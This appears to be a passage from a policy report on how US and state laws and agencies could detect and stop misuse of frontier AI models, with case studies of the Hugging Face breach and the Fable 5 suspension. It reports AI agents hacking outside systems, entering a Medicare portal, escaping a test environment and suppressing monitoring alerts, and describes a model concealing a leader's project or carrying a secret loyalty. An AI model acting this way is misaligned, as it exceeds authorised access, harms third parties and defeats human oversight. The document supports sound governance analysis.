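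- a system's concealment of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
- loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

None of these events counts if it happens during structured testing. The Hugging Face breach began during OpenAI's own test of an unreleased model, so Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) asks whether the bill would cover a similar incident.

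A model that does what the chief executive wants does not fit unintended conduct or loss of control well. The other two incidents, concealment and interference with a shutdown, fit better. If he told the model to hide his project from the company's monitoring, the model would have concealed its actions, and the definition does not require the concealment to be unintended or dangerous. If the head of security lawfully ordered a shutdown and the chief executive blocked it, that might count as interference, since the definition does not specify who must interfere.

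A bigger obstacle is the definition of a covered company. The company must operate a system whose development used more than $100 million of computing power, make "such technology" available to third parties and earn at least $500 million a year from it. If "such technology" means that one system, the bill doesn't cover a model that never leaves the lab, which is how Broadband Breakfast reads it. On a looser reading, a lab that sells one large model would be covered for all its large models. The department would have to update the definitions by rule every year and could clarify which reading applies.

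### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), H.R. 9925, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the "development, deployment, or internal use" of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on the same day as the kill switch bill. Any company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations could receive an order, whatever its revenue. That includes a lab that sells so little that it is exempt from California's quarterly summaries.

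An order can apply to particular people or purposes, so the Secretary could stop one executive's project without stopping the rest of the lab's work. According to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order needs only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days. A final order needs a written finding, lasts 90 days and can be renewed only on a fresh finding. Unless the Secretary decides otherwise, it also covers later models trained largely on the suspended one, which would help against a secret loyalty that one model passes to the next. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or directs someone else to, faces up to ten years in prison. A chief executive could therefore be punished personally, but only for defying the order, not for the misuse that led to it.

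The threshold is very high. As in California, a single incident of a listed kind must risk causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill adds cyber weapons to the list, so an attack could qualify even if a human supervised every step, as long as the model gave help that is not publicly available. It excludes falls in share value, so a scheme that cut a rival's market value by $5 billion would not meet the threshold through that loss alone. The bill defines "imminent" as present or impending but sets no minimum probability.

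Some less prominent clauses may be more useful against misuse by leaders. A large developer would have to comply with its own published safety framework, and the attorney general could ask a court to enforce compliance and seek penalties of up to $1 million a day. A new Under Secretary of Commerce would set minimum requirements for these frameworks. If those requirements included logs that covered executives, secretly exempting an executive from them would be a breach, and the attorney general could seek an injunction without proving that a catastrophe was near. The requirements would still have to help manage catastrophic risk.

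The largest developers would also have to give licensed outside verifiers access to their records, staff and systems. The Under Secretary could demand an extra assessment at any time in response to a significant change in risk, which would provide an option short of a suspension. A verifier who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then act but would not have to.

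Employees could report incidents confidentially through a channel open to any member of the public. But the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the bill contains no whistleblower protections, so an engineer who used the channel could lose their job.

The bill would also make its emergency orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. In June 2026 the Commerce Department improvised by using export controls to bar foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone until the department lifted the controls later that month, Roll Call reported. The bill would prevent officials from improvising in this way to address an imminent catastrophic risk, leaving them only the emergency orders,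 which have a narrower trigger.

### Proposals that depend on release

Other proposals focus on a model's release. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and supply code, training data and model weights on request. They could not deploy an advanced model without complying, and violations would cost at least $1 million a day. One strength of the bill is that refusing access is itself a violation. But deployment means giving access outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not threaten a lab that never planned to release the model.

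Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would impose a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the bill, the government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) noted in mid-September that the senators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Another Senate draft would give the government 45 days' access to a model. If those days count back from a release date, the access period would never begin for a model without one.

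A separate duty of care in Senator Marsha Blackburn's bill concerns foreseeable harm to users, according to her office's *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*. It may not cover harm to other people when a chief executive is the only user of a private project.

Anthropic has circulated its own draft. Business Today, citing Politico, reported that it would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model evading its developer's control. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, as an OSHA inspector's superiors must, and no other agency could halt a model's development, deployment or internal use.

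It is unclear whether the judge could stop internal use. Business Today describes a power to block "release or deployment", while *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), by the law firm Baker Botts, refers to a model's "release or use". If Business Today's narrower wording is right, the draft would forbid every other agency to halt internal use and give the Commerce Department no way to halt it either. Baker Botts stresses that the draft is early and private.

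### The covert campaign under each proposal

Most of these proposals would give an agency little basis to act against the Californian chief executive who uses an unreleased, helpful-only model to defeat a tax on data centres, because his fake news sites and invented residents cause no deaths or property damage.

| Proposal | Trigger | May or must the government act? | Could it stop the campaign? |
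|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A covered incident has occurred | May | Only if the model hid the project from monitoring, or he blocked a lawful shutdown, and the bill covers unreleased models |
| FRONTIER Act: emergency order | Imminent risk of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | May | No |
| FRONTIER Act: injunction | The lab breaks its own framework | May | Possibly, if the framework requires logs of executives' use |
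| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Refusal to take part in testing, or deployment without it | Penalty for violations | No |
| Senate duty-of-care draft | The government judges a model unsafe to release | Not settled | No |
| Anthropic's draft | Imminent danger of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | May ask a judge | No |

Having the model also break into his opponents' computers would not change the results much. The attack could count as help with a cyber weapon under the FRONTIER Act, but stealing a campaign's emails is unlikely to do $1 billion in damage. The kill switch bill would still apply only if there was concealment or a blocked shutdown, because he intended the attack. Crowell & Moring mention two bills that would let people sue over hacking by AI agents, but the victims would have to know whose agent it was.

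Lowering the thresholds would not solve the problem, because a manipulated vote has no obvious dollar value. A threshold of $1 million would miss it almost as easily as one of $1 billion. The bills mostly lack a trigger for the conduct itself. Representative Ro Khanna reportedly plans a bill with criminal penalties for AI company employees who deploy unauthorised systems or disable technical safeguards. A rule like that could cover the chief executive's use of a helpful-only model, provided he could not authorise it himself.

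### Duties on companies instead of models

Most of these proposals start from a model's size, but Ball and Ramakrishnan would start from the company. In their illustration, a law would cover any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research in the previous calendar year, or planned to in the current one. This spending test decides who has duties but does not by itself decide when an agency may step in.

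Their case against model thresholds begins with o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024. It performed better when it had more computing power to work through a question, so the computing power used in training was no longer a reliable guide to what it could do. The much smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below the usual threshold. Training is also difficult to measure, because regulators would have to decide whether to count failed runs or the work of generating artificial training data. Companies could adjust how they account for training to stay just under the threshold.

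Some dangers come from a developer's conduct rather than from the properties of a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan give the example of a developer that uses a model internally to make money on financial markets, where the risk depends on the staff, strategies and other models involved. In another example, a developer secretly abolishes an internal safeguard. A rule about models would not cover that decision, although it resembles a chief executive exempting himself from the lab's logs.

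In the covert campaign, the chief executive could use the frontier model for the plan and a small model to write the residents' messages. If the duty to keep logs applied only to frontier models, the small model's logs might be missing. A duty on the company could cover both models. It could also require the company to tell the agency when anyone changed who could read any model's logs.

Spending is also a proxy, since a company might reach the frontier cheaply or acquire a powerful model that someone else paid to train. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that the threshold may need changing, but expect this to happen less often because companies change more slowly than models. They also leave open what the duties should be. Duties that cover the whole company would let officials look into far more of its ordinary business, so legislators would have to define them more tightly. The FRONTIER Act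 combines the approaches by using computing power to define a frontier model, then adding duties based on a company's revenue and spending.

### False alarms and missed cases

Any trigger will sometimes stop honest work and sometimes miss misuse, and a change that reduces one error usually increases the other. Suppose labs run 10,000 internal projects and leaders misuse 20 of them. A sensitive trigger catches 18 but also suspends 5 per cent of the honest projects, or 499. A strict trigger catches 10 and suspends 0.5 per cent of the honest projects, or about 50. About 3.5 per cent of the projects suspended under the sensitive trigger involve misuse, compared with about 17 per cent under the strict one. Most suspended projects would be honest under either trigger, because misuse is rare.

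Whether that is tolerable depends on what the errors cost. Let p be the chance that a suspended project involves misuse, M the harm that suspension would prevent and F the cost of suspending an honest project. Suspension is worthwhile on average when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which means

p > F / (M + F).

If a two-week suspension of one project costs $10 million and misuse would do $1 billion of harm, the threshold is about 1 per cent. Both triggers meet it, but the sensitive one does more good because it prevents $8 billion more harm than the strict one and costs about $4.5 billion more in lost work. If the agency can only shut down the whole lab, at a cost of $1 billion each time, the threshold rises to 50 per cent and neither trigger meets it.

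How certain the agency must be before it acts should therefore depend on how drastic its order is. If it had a modest suspicion, the law could require it to demand the logs and forbid the lab to delete them. If the lab refused, gave a false answer or committed a clear breach, the agency could be allowed to suspend the project for two weeks. It could be required to convince a judge that serious harm was likely before stopping the whole lab's work. The kill switch bill partly follows this approach by directing the department to consider graduated measures, from slowing a system down to shutting it off. But the department could issue emergency orders, even mild ones, only after an incident.

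M is always partly a guess, especially when the harm is political. An agency that set M high enough could justify suspending almost anything, which is one reason to fear giving a government this power. Triggers based on conduct and obstruction limit the agency's discretion because it has to point to something the lab did.

### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. They have a majority of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 of the 100 seats in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, and President Trump can veto what passes, so a power to stop labs would need Republican support.

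House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus on 18 November. He wants to pass the kill switch bill before the outgoing Congress ends on 3 January, but it was still with the Homeland Security Committee in late November, Broadband Breakfast reported. LegiScan lists the FRONTIER Act as pending before the Energy and Commerce Committee (*FRONTIER Act*, 2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bills before it ends, their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

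Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to the changes. The version introduced in July would override the California, New York and Illinois laws on frontier models. Her 19 November outline would let states keep stronger rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), but she has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues add that the new version would expand incident reporting and require audits when AI systems help build their successors. None of the changes they list would lower the threshold for an emergency order.

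## Response capacity and speed

Response capacity is the staff, skill, access, budget and delegated authority an agency needs to assess and stop misuse. Response time runs from the start of the misuse to the moment an intervention takes effect. Suppose an official with a confidential report learns on a Friday evening that a lab's chief executive has locked everyone else out of a project's logs. Even if Congress has passed a law with a well-drafted trigger that lets the agency suspend the project, someone still has to judge how serious the situation is, find a lawyer, get a signature and make sure the machines stop.

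### What an agency needs

Before that Friday evening, the agency should have:

- staff who can read a model's evaluations and usage logs, and can tell security testing from an attack;
- its own means of testing models, including computing power that the lab does not control;
- secure access to the lab's systems, so that staff can inspect sensitive records without copying them to a less well protected government server;
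- lawyers who have drafted the likely orders in advance;
- an official with authority to sign at night, and a deputy for when that official is on a plane.

Staffing a desk day and night takes about 4.2 full-time employees, before allowing for holidays and illness, because a week has 168 hours and each employee works about 40 of them. A small agency could instead use an on-call rota, as long as everyone on it can understand what a caller is describing.

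A company must also be able to carry out an order to shut a model down. If it runs copies in several data centres, it may not have a quick way to stop them all. According to Roll Call, the AI Kill Switch Act would therefore fine a company up to $2 million a day for being unable to shut its system down, with a separate, larger fine for defying an order.

### Staff and budgets

The offices that receive labs' reports are very small. The table compares them with testing institutes and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has inspected reactors since 1975.

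| Body | Staff | Money | What it can do to a lab or plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services, work on SB 53 | 2 positions proposed for 2026–27 | $618,000 a year proposed | Receive reports |
| California Department of Justice, work on SB 53 | 8 positions proposed for 2026–27 | $2.2 million proposed | Sue |
| New York's new AI office | First full-time employee in September 2026, more to follow | $10.4 million to implement the RAISE Act | Receive reports, write reporting rules |
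| EU AI Office | More than 125 (2025) | Part of the European Commission's budget | Demand information, evaluate models; the Commission can fine |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | A small team in a federal standards agency | Up to $10 million for its predecessor (2024) | Test models if the lab agrees |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | About £66 million a year (2025) | Test models if the lab agrees |
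| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 (2025) | About $950 million a year (2025) | License, inspect and shut down |

California's figures come from the governor's budget proposal, which the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) set out in March. The emergency office's two employees would create a channel for reporting incidents and another for labs' confidential summaries. The agenda also lists a proposal for three positions and $668,000 to help cities and counties plan pet rescues during evacuations. The whole office has 1,914 positions and a $3 billion budget, most of it for disaster grants.

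Two people could easily read what labs send, since five large developers filing every quarter would produce 20 summaries a year. But the two could not also test the models or study usage logs, even if the law let them. The office also started slowly. Early in 2026 it had no official reporting system and offered labs a contact address instead, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence*.

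The state's Department of Justice would have more people. An earlier bill analysis by the California Legislature listed eight posts there, for attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries, plus outside consultants. That estimate assumed the department would review incident reports, but late amendments sent the reports to the emergency office, whose costs the analysis had not counted.

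New York has committed more money. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк посилює контроль за ШІ* put the state's budget for the RAISE Act at $10.4 million, for computer systems and a compliance team of unstated size. On 21 September Governor Kathy Hochul announced the first full-time employee of the state's new AI oversight office, Marc Gilman, formerly the chief lawyer of a compliance technology company (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Technology and cybersecurity staff elsewhere in the Department of Financial Services were already working on the act. Large developers will also have to pay assessments to the state (WRFA, *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*), so the office's budget could grow with the industry. In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New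 York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

Few government bodies have both the technical skill to test frontier models and the legal authority to act. Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best government testers in the world but cannot order a lab to do anything. California's attorney general can take a lab to court but has to hire consultants to understand the evidence. The EU AI Office comes closest to having both, though many of its staff promote AI research and industry instead of supervising models, and its authority over models used only inside a company is disputed.

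The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, a mature inspectorate, keeps at least two inspectors at every operating plant and staffs an operations centre day and night. A plant that declares an emergency must notify the commission within an hour, and the commission can issue orders that take effect immediately. In March 1987, about a week after hearing that control-room operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty, it ordered the plant to shut down. The commission acted on conduct, before any accident had occurred, and conduct is also the most promising kind of trigger for responding to misuse by lab leaders. However, it learned of the problem from an allegation, even though it already had inspectors at the plant.

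The nuclear commission also licenses reactors and regulates medical isotopes and waste, so a new AI agency would not need 2,800 people to match it, but it would need more than two. It would also hire from the same small group of specialists as the labs. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, notes that since finishing their work, one contributor has joined California's emergency office, another has joined Anthropic and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

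Private auditors could supply some of the missing skill. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, has signed laws that create a register of AI auditors and a framework for independent verification organisations, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). But auditors depend on labs for work, and Rif Saurous of METR told a state Senate hearing in October that they are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with labs. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reported his remark and a proposal to let the state assign auditors to labs and revoke auditors' licences. An agency that relied on these auditors would still need a few people able to judge the quality of their audits.

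### The Boeing 737 MAX

A large, experienced agency can have the facts and the power to act on them, and still not do so. On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. Software that relied on a single faulty sensor had repeatedly pushed the nose down. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, could have grounded the aircraft at once. Instead, on 7 November it ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for regaining control.

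In early December, FAA staff estimated that if nobody fixed the design, there would be about 15 fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, an average of one every three years. They assumed a fleet of about 4,800 aircraft flying for some 45 years. FAA officials judged that the instructions to pilots would contain the risk while Boeing rewrote the software, so the aircraft kept flying.

On 10 March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the European Union the day after that. On 12 March the FAA's acting head said there was no basis for a grounding. The FAA grounded the aircraft on 13 March, about 100 days after its own estimate and 135 days after the first crash.

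A House committee made the FAA's estimate public in December 2019. The estimate did not predict a second crash within months, and a temporary fix is often a sensible response to a rare fault. The officials, however, had no rule about how many expected crashes were too many. They had to decide under pressure, when the drawbacks of grounding the planes were obvious and the benefits uncertain, and each week without a crash made waiting look more reasonable. An AI agency that learned of a 5 per cent chance of serious misuse would be in much the same position unless it had decided beforehand how to respond to a risk of that size.

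Capacity mattered as well. The FAA let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. In 2019, its acting head told senators that bringing that work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. When an agency depends on a company's engineers to explain a danger, they will often say it is under control.

### The nuclear inspectors' clock

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material around the world, has thought harder than most regulators about how fast it needs to be. Its inspectors try to detect when a state diverts material from a civilian programme to make a bomb. In principle, they should detect the diversion before the state can turn the material into weapon parts, because after that, nobody can stop it from building the weapon.

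The IAEA therefore bases its detection goals on how much nuclear material a cheating state would need and how quickly it could convert that material for use in a bomb. It defines a "significant quantity", roughly the amount from which a state might make one bomb, as 8 kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. Its estimates of conversion time assume that the state has already built and tested the factories it needs.

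| Material | Time to convert it into weapon parts | Goal for detecting a diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium as metal | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials as pure, unirradiated compounds | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in spent fuel | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals match the conversion times only in order of magnitude. A state that diverted plutonium metal could finish converting it about three weeks before the inspectors' deadline. The IAEA accepts this gap partly because inspecting every store of metal weekly would be expensive, and partly because the state could not be sure of escaping notice for the whole month. In any case, few states hold such metal in civilian programmes.

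A response can also come years after detection. The public learned in August 2002 that Iran was building an undeclared enrichment plant at Natanz. The United Nations Security Council first imposed sanctions over Iran's nuclear programme in December 2006, more than four years later. Diplomats spent some of that time negotiating, so not all of it was delay, but no inspection schedule could have shortened it.

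The same reasoning works for an AI lab. If a leader's project needs a time T to achieve its purpose, an intervention prevents it only if

time to report + time to read + time to refer + time to order < T.

The IAEA assumes that a would-be bomb-maker has the factories ready. A lab's chief executive actually is in that position, because the model and the computers are already running, so misuse may take little time. Stealing a rival's files might take days, and a covert political campaign might take a couple of months. Training a secret loyalty into a new model might take longer.

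### A time budget

The times below are assumptions, except for the reporting deadlines. An agency would take 14 days to read a report, 14 days to refer it to someone with legal authority and 7 days to get a court order. Another assumption is that a law allows such an order, though none of the state acts does. An on-site evaluator would take two days to notice something odd, one to understand it, and one to issue an order and see it carried out.

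| Route | Report | Read | Refer | Order | Total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summary | up to 90 | 14 | 14 | 7 | up to 125 |
| Incident report within 15 days, as in California | 15 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 50 |
| Incident report within 72 hours, as in New York | 3 | 14 | 14 | 7 | 38 |
| Evaluator on site with a statutory stop order | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 |

These numbers understate how long a response could take. Bank supervisors took nine months to lower a rating for Silicon Valley Bank. The deadline for an incident report also runs from the day the lab discovers the incident, which may be long after it began. SB 53 does not define "discover", and Mondaq advises companies to define it themselves.

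An agency that receives quarterly summaries cannot stop a project shorter than 35 days, because it needs 35 days after a quarter closes to read the summary, refer the case and obtain an order. If a project starts on a random day and lasts L days, where L is between 35 and 125, the chance that the order arrives before it ends is (L − 35)/90, or 28 per cent for a 60-day project. But a chief executive can choose the start date. If he starts just after a quarter closes, the order will arrive too late to stop any project shorter than 125 days.

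*Trust but Verify* defends SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks, so that legislators can write better rules later. Quarterly summaries are reasonable for that purpose. An official can compare them over a year and see which labs use their internal models more widely, even if every project the summaries describe has already finished.

Shortening the reporting deadline would remove only part of the delay. In November 2026 Newsom released recommendations that would cut California's deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and let state officials order an emergency shutdown. Such an order would take effect immediately, and the developer could challenge it in court afterwards, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Together these changes would remove 20 of the 50 days, leaving two for reporting and 28 for the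 agency to read the report and refer it. If the agency had enough skilled staff to read the report in one day and refer it the next, the total would fall to four days, as fast as an evaluator on site. Hiring staff may therefore be the easiest way to save time, because it needs funding but no new legal power.

This route would begin only when a lab reported on itself, however fast the agency became. California's emergency order would also require compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of losing control of the model, so it would not cover a covert political campaign. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted the legislation, and asked lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he leaves office (Saxena, in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). Lawmakers return to Sacramento on 7 December.

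Delay also matters because the models keep improving while officials read. METR estimated in January 2026 that the length of tasks leading models can complete with a 50% success rate had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. In May, Britain's AI Security Institute put the doubling time at about 4.2 months, using METR's stricter measure, which requires an 80% success rate.

| Response time | Growth in task length at an 89-day doubling | Growth at a 4.2-month doubling |
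|---|---|---|
| 125 days | 2.7 times | 2.0 times |
| 50 days | 1.5 times | 1.3 times |
| 4 days | 3 per cent | 2 per cent |

Task length is only a rough guide to what a model could do for a dishonest leader, and the trend may not continue. But 125 days is also longer than some models stay at the frontier. OpenAI began rolling out GPT-6 Astra in early September and released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An order naming a model described in a quarterly summary could easily arrive after the lab had moved to that model's successor, so the order would have to cover successors too.

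### The Hugging Face breach

The incidents of 2026 can help test these assumptions. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face's investigators recovered actions by OpenAI's agents from 9 to 13 July, and that the activity inside Hugging Face's own systems lasted about two and a half days. Day 0 in this chronology is 11 July, when the attack on those systems began.

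| Date in 2026 | Event or decision | Day |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | The attack on Hugging Face begins | 0 |
| 13 July | The attack ends | 2 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 5 |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses that its models were responsible | 10 |
| 18 August | OpenAI reports on its new safeguards and pauses | 38 |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry | 62 at most |
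| 18 September | Newsom orders state agencies to recommend stronger laws | 69 |
| 30 September | An FTC official confirms an industry-wide investigation | 81 |
| October | California's attorney general serves a subpoena on OpenAI | 82 to 112 |
| 16 November | California sues OpenAI | 128 |

Diario TI reported that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. No public authority helped end it. An on-site evaluator who could stop the work might also have been too late, since the attack lasted less than four days. A lab needs automatic controls that can cut off agents this fast without waiting for anyone to act. Regulators can require such controls and test them in advance, but cannot replace them.

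OpenAI disclosed its role less than 15 days after the attack began, although SB 53's 15-day deadline did not apply because the breach fell short of the law's reporting threshold. According to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have required the largest developers to have outside audits and a kill switch. His order of 18 September asked for recommendations on both.

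The official inquiries came much later. Axios reported Hawley's in September. It also reported that the FTC had begun its investigation before OpenAI disclosed the breach, so that investigation was not simply a response to the disclosure. *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (Lecher, 2026) reports that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation in September and filed suit on 16 November. The 128 days to that filing are close to the 125 in the time budget, but the budget runs until an order is granted, and a judge may take months or years to decide whether to grant one.

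Bonta based his two claims on the state's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance, an old doctrine about conduct that harms a whole community, rather than on new AI legislation. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reported that he wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out for a problem every major lab has identified, and that it has worked openly to fix the problem. No court has ruled on the allegations.

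The suit also seeks $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of the roughly 80 reported incidents as one violation, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is three minutes of revenue for OpenAI at its September rate. The court could count violations differently, as a New Mexico court did with Meta, and the claim for profits could be worth far more.

Investigators learned a lot once they could ask questions. OpenAI had publicly reported 27 incidents in which it lost control of its agents, but it told California Attorney General Rob Bonta's office about more than 80, according to the complaint. The larger figure counts the company's own reports, not separate attacks. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* describes the subpoena that the office served in October. An agency with the power to demand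 documents in July might have had the larger figure by the end of the summer.

Another episode in the complaint shows that a lab can detect a problem well before it responds. On 20 September an agent escaped its test environment during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI allegedly detected this within minutes, but nothing stopped the run automatically, and it continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened. That is very fast for an institution, but a capable agent can do a lot in that time. Monitoring itself can also fail. In early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, so an evaluator who relied only on those alerts could have missed what the agents were doing.

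### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, according to California's complaint, OpenAI's models gained access to non-public data on Australian government websites, including a portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government received notice 84 days later, in late August or September.

During those 84 days, Australian officials could not check whose records were involved or warn anyone. If reading, referral and an order had then taken the 35 days set out in the time budget, the officials' response would have taken effect on day 119. By then, at the faster of the two growth rates, the length of tasks that the leading models could complete would have almost doubled.

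A short reporting deadline might not have prevented the delay, because the reporting period would have started only when someone at the lab noticed the access. None of the three American state laws requires a lab to tell a foreign government that the lab's models have entered one of that government's websites. A duty to notify the victim directly would have been more useful, because the people who ran the portal could have blocked the agents without an order from a regulator.

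AI agents carried out both incidents, and no leader is known to have ordered either. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI published a technical report and brought in outside investigators. A chief executive who had ordered the attack would have tried to prevent the disclosure on day 10, and without it the official inquiries might have had no company to investigate.

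## Whether the state should hold the power to stop a model

### The order of 12 June 2026

Officials took weeks or months to respond to the Hugging Face breach, but a month before it, the US government had caused a lab to withdraw two frontier models worldwide in one evening. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model, including foreign nationals in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check its customers' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours.

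No law written for AI gave the Commerce Department this power, so it used export controls. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two provisions the letter cited. One, a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other, a regulation, lets the department tell a company privately that it needs a licence if its products might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. It is hard to see how a rule about a few countries justifies an order about every foreigner. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions whether access to a model is an export. Export law controls the release of technology, but a customer who types a question and reads the answer never sees the model's code or its weights,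 the numbers that make it work.

The department acted after learning that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that the method enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the researchers had found only a few minor software flaws, which other public models could also find. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that all eight models the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. Katie Moussouris, a security expert who read the report unpaid at Anthropic's request, told The Atlantic that it showed "the model working as intended" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

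It is doubtful that the government had good information. The letter gave no details of the danger, and by that evening officials had offered only verbal evidence, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said that assessing models was the job of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the department. But Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. If so, the department's own testers did not find the weakness the order was supposed to address.

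Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* gives the best defence of the order, which is that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capabilities should stop access first and settle the technical merits later. That is sensible when a mistaken stop does little harm, but this order cut off a product that Anthropic said had reached hundreds of millions of people.

Very little outside review was available. Kessler said that the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review export licence applications, did not have to approve a letter of this kind (S&P Global, 2026). The 2018 act also exempts export control decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, the law under which companies normally challenge federal agencies in court (GovInfo). ACUS, a federal body that studies how agencies work, examined a similar exemption in an earlier export law in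 1991 and doubted that it needed to be so broad. A company can still argue that an agency exceeded its authority or violated the Constitution. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026), so the suit produced no ruling on whether the order was lawful.

On 26 June the department exempted some trusted American organisations and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, and on 30 June it lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It had also promised the government earlier access to new models, staff to work beside government testers, and computing power for government research. DW reports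 that Lutnick's letter listed further commitments, including a promise to report malicious activity, and said that the department could reimpose the controls.

A government can therefore stop a model within hours, whereas an order based on a quarterly summary might take 125 days. But this speed depended on Amazon's researchers being able to use the model, and nobody outside a lab can test a model that the lab keeps to itself. The order also applied only to foreigners, so an American chief executive could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5 for a private project while the order kept the lab's foreign engineers, who might have noticed the project, away from the model.

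### Officials with motives of their own

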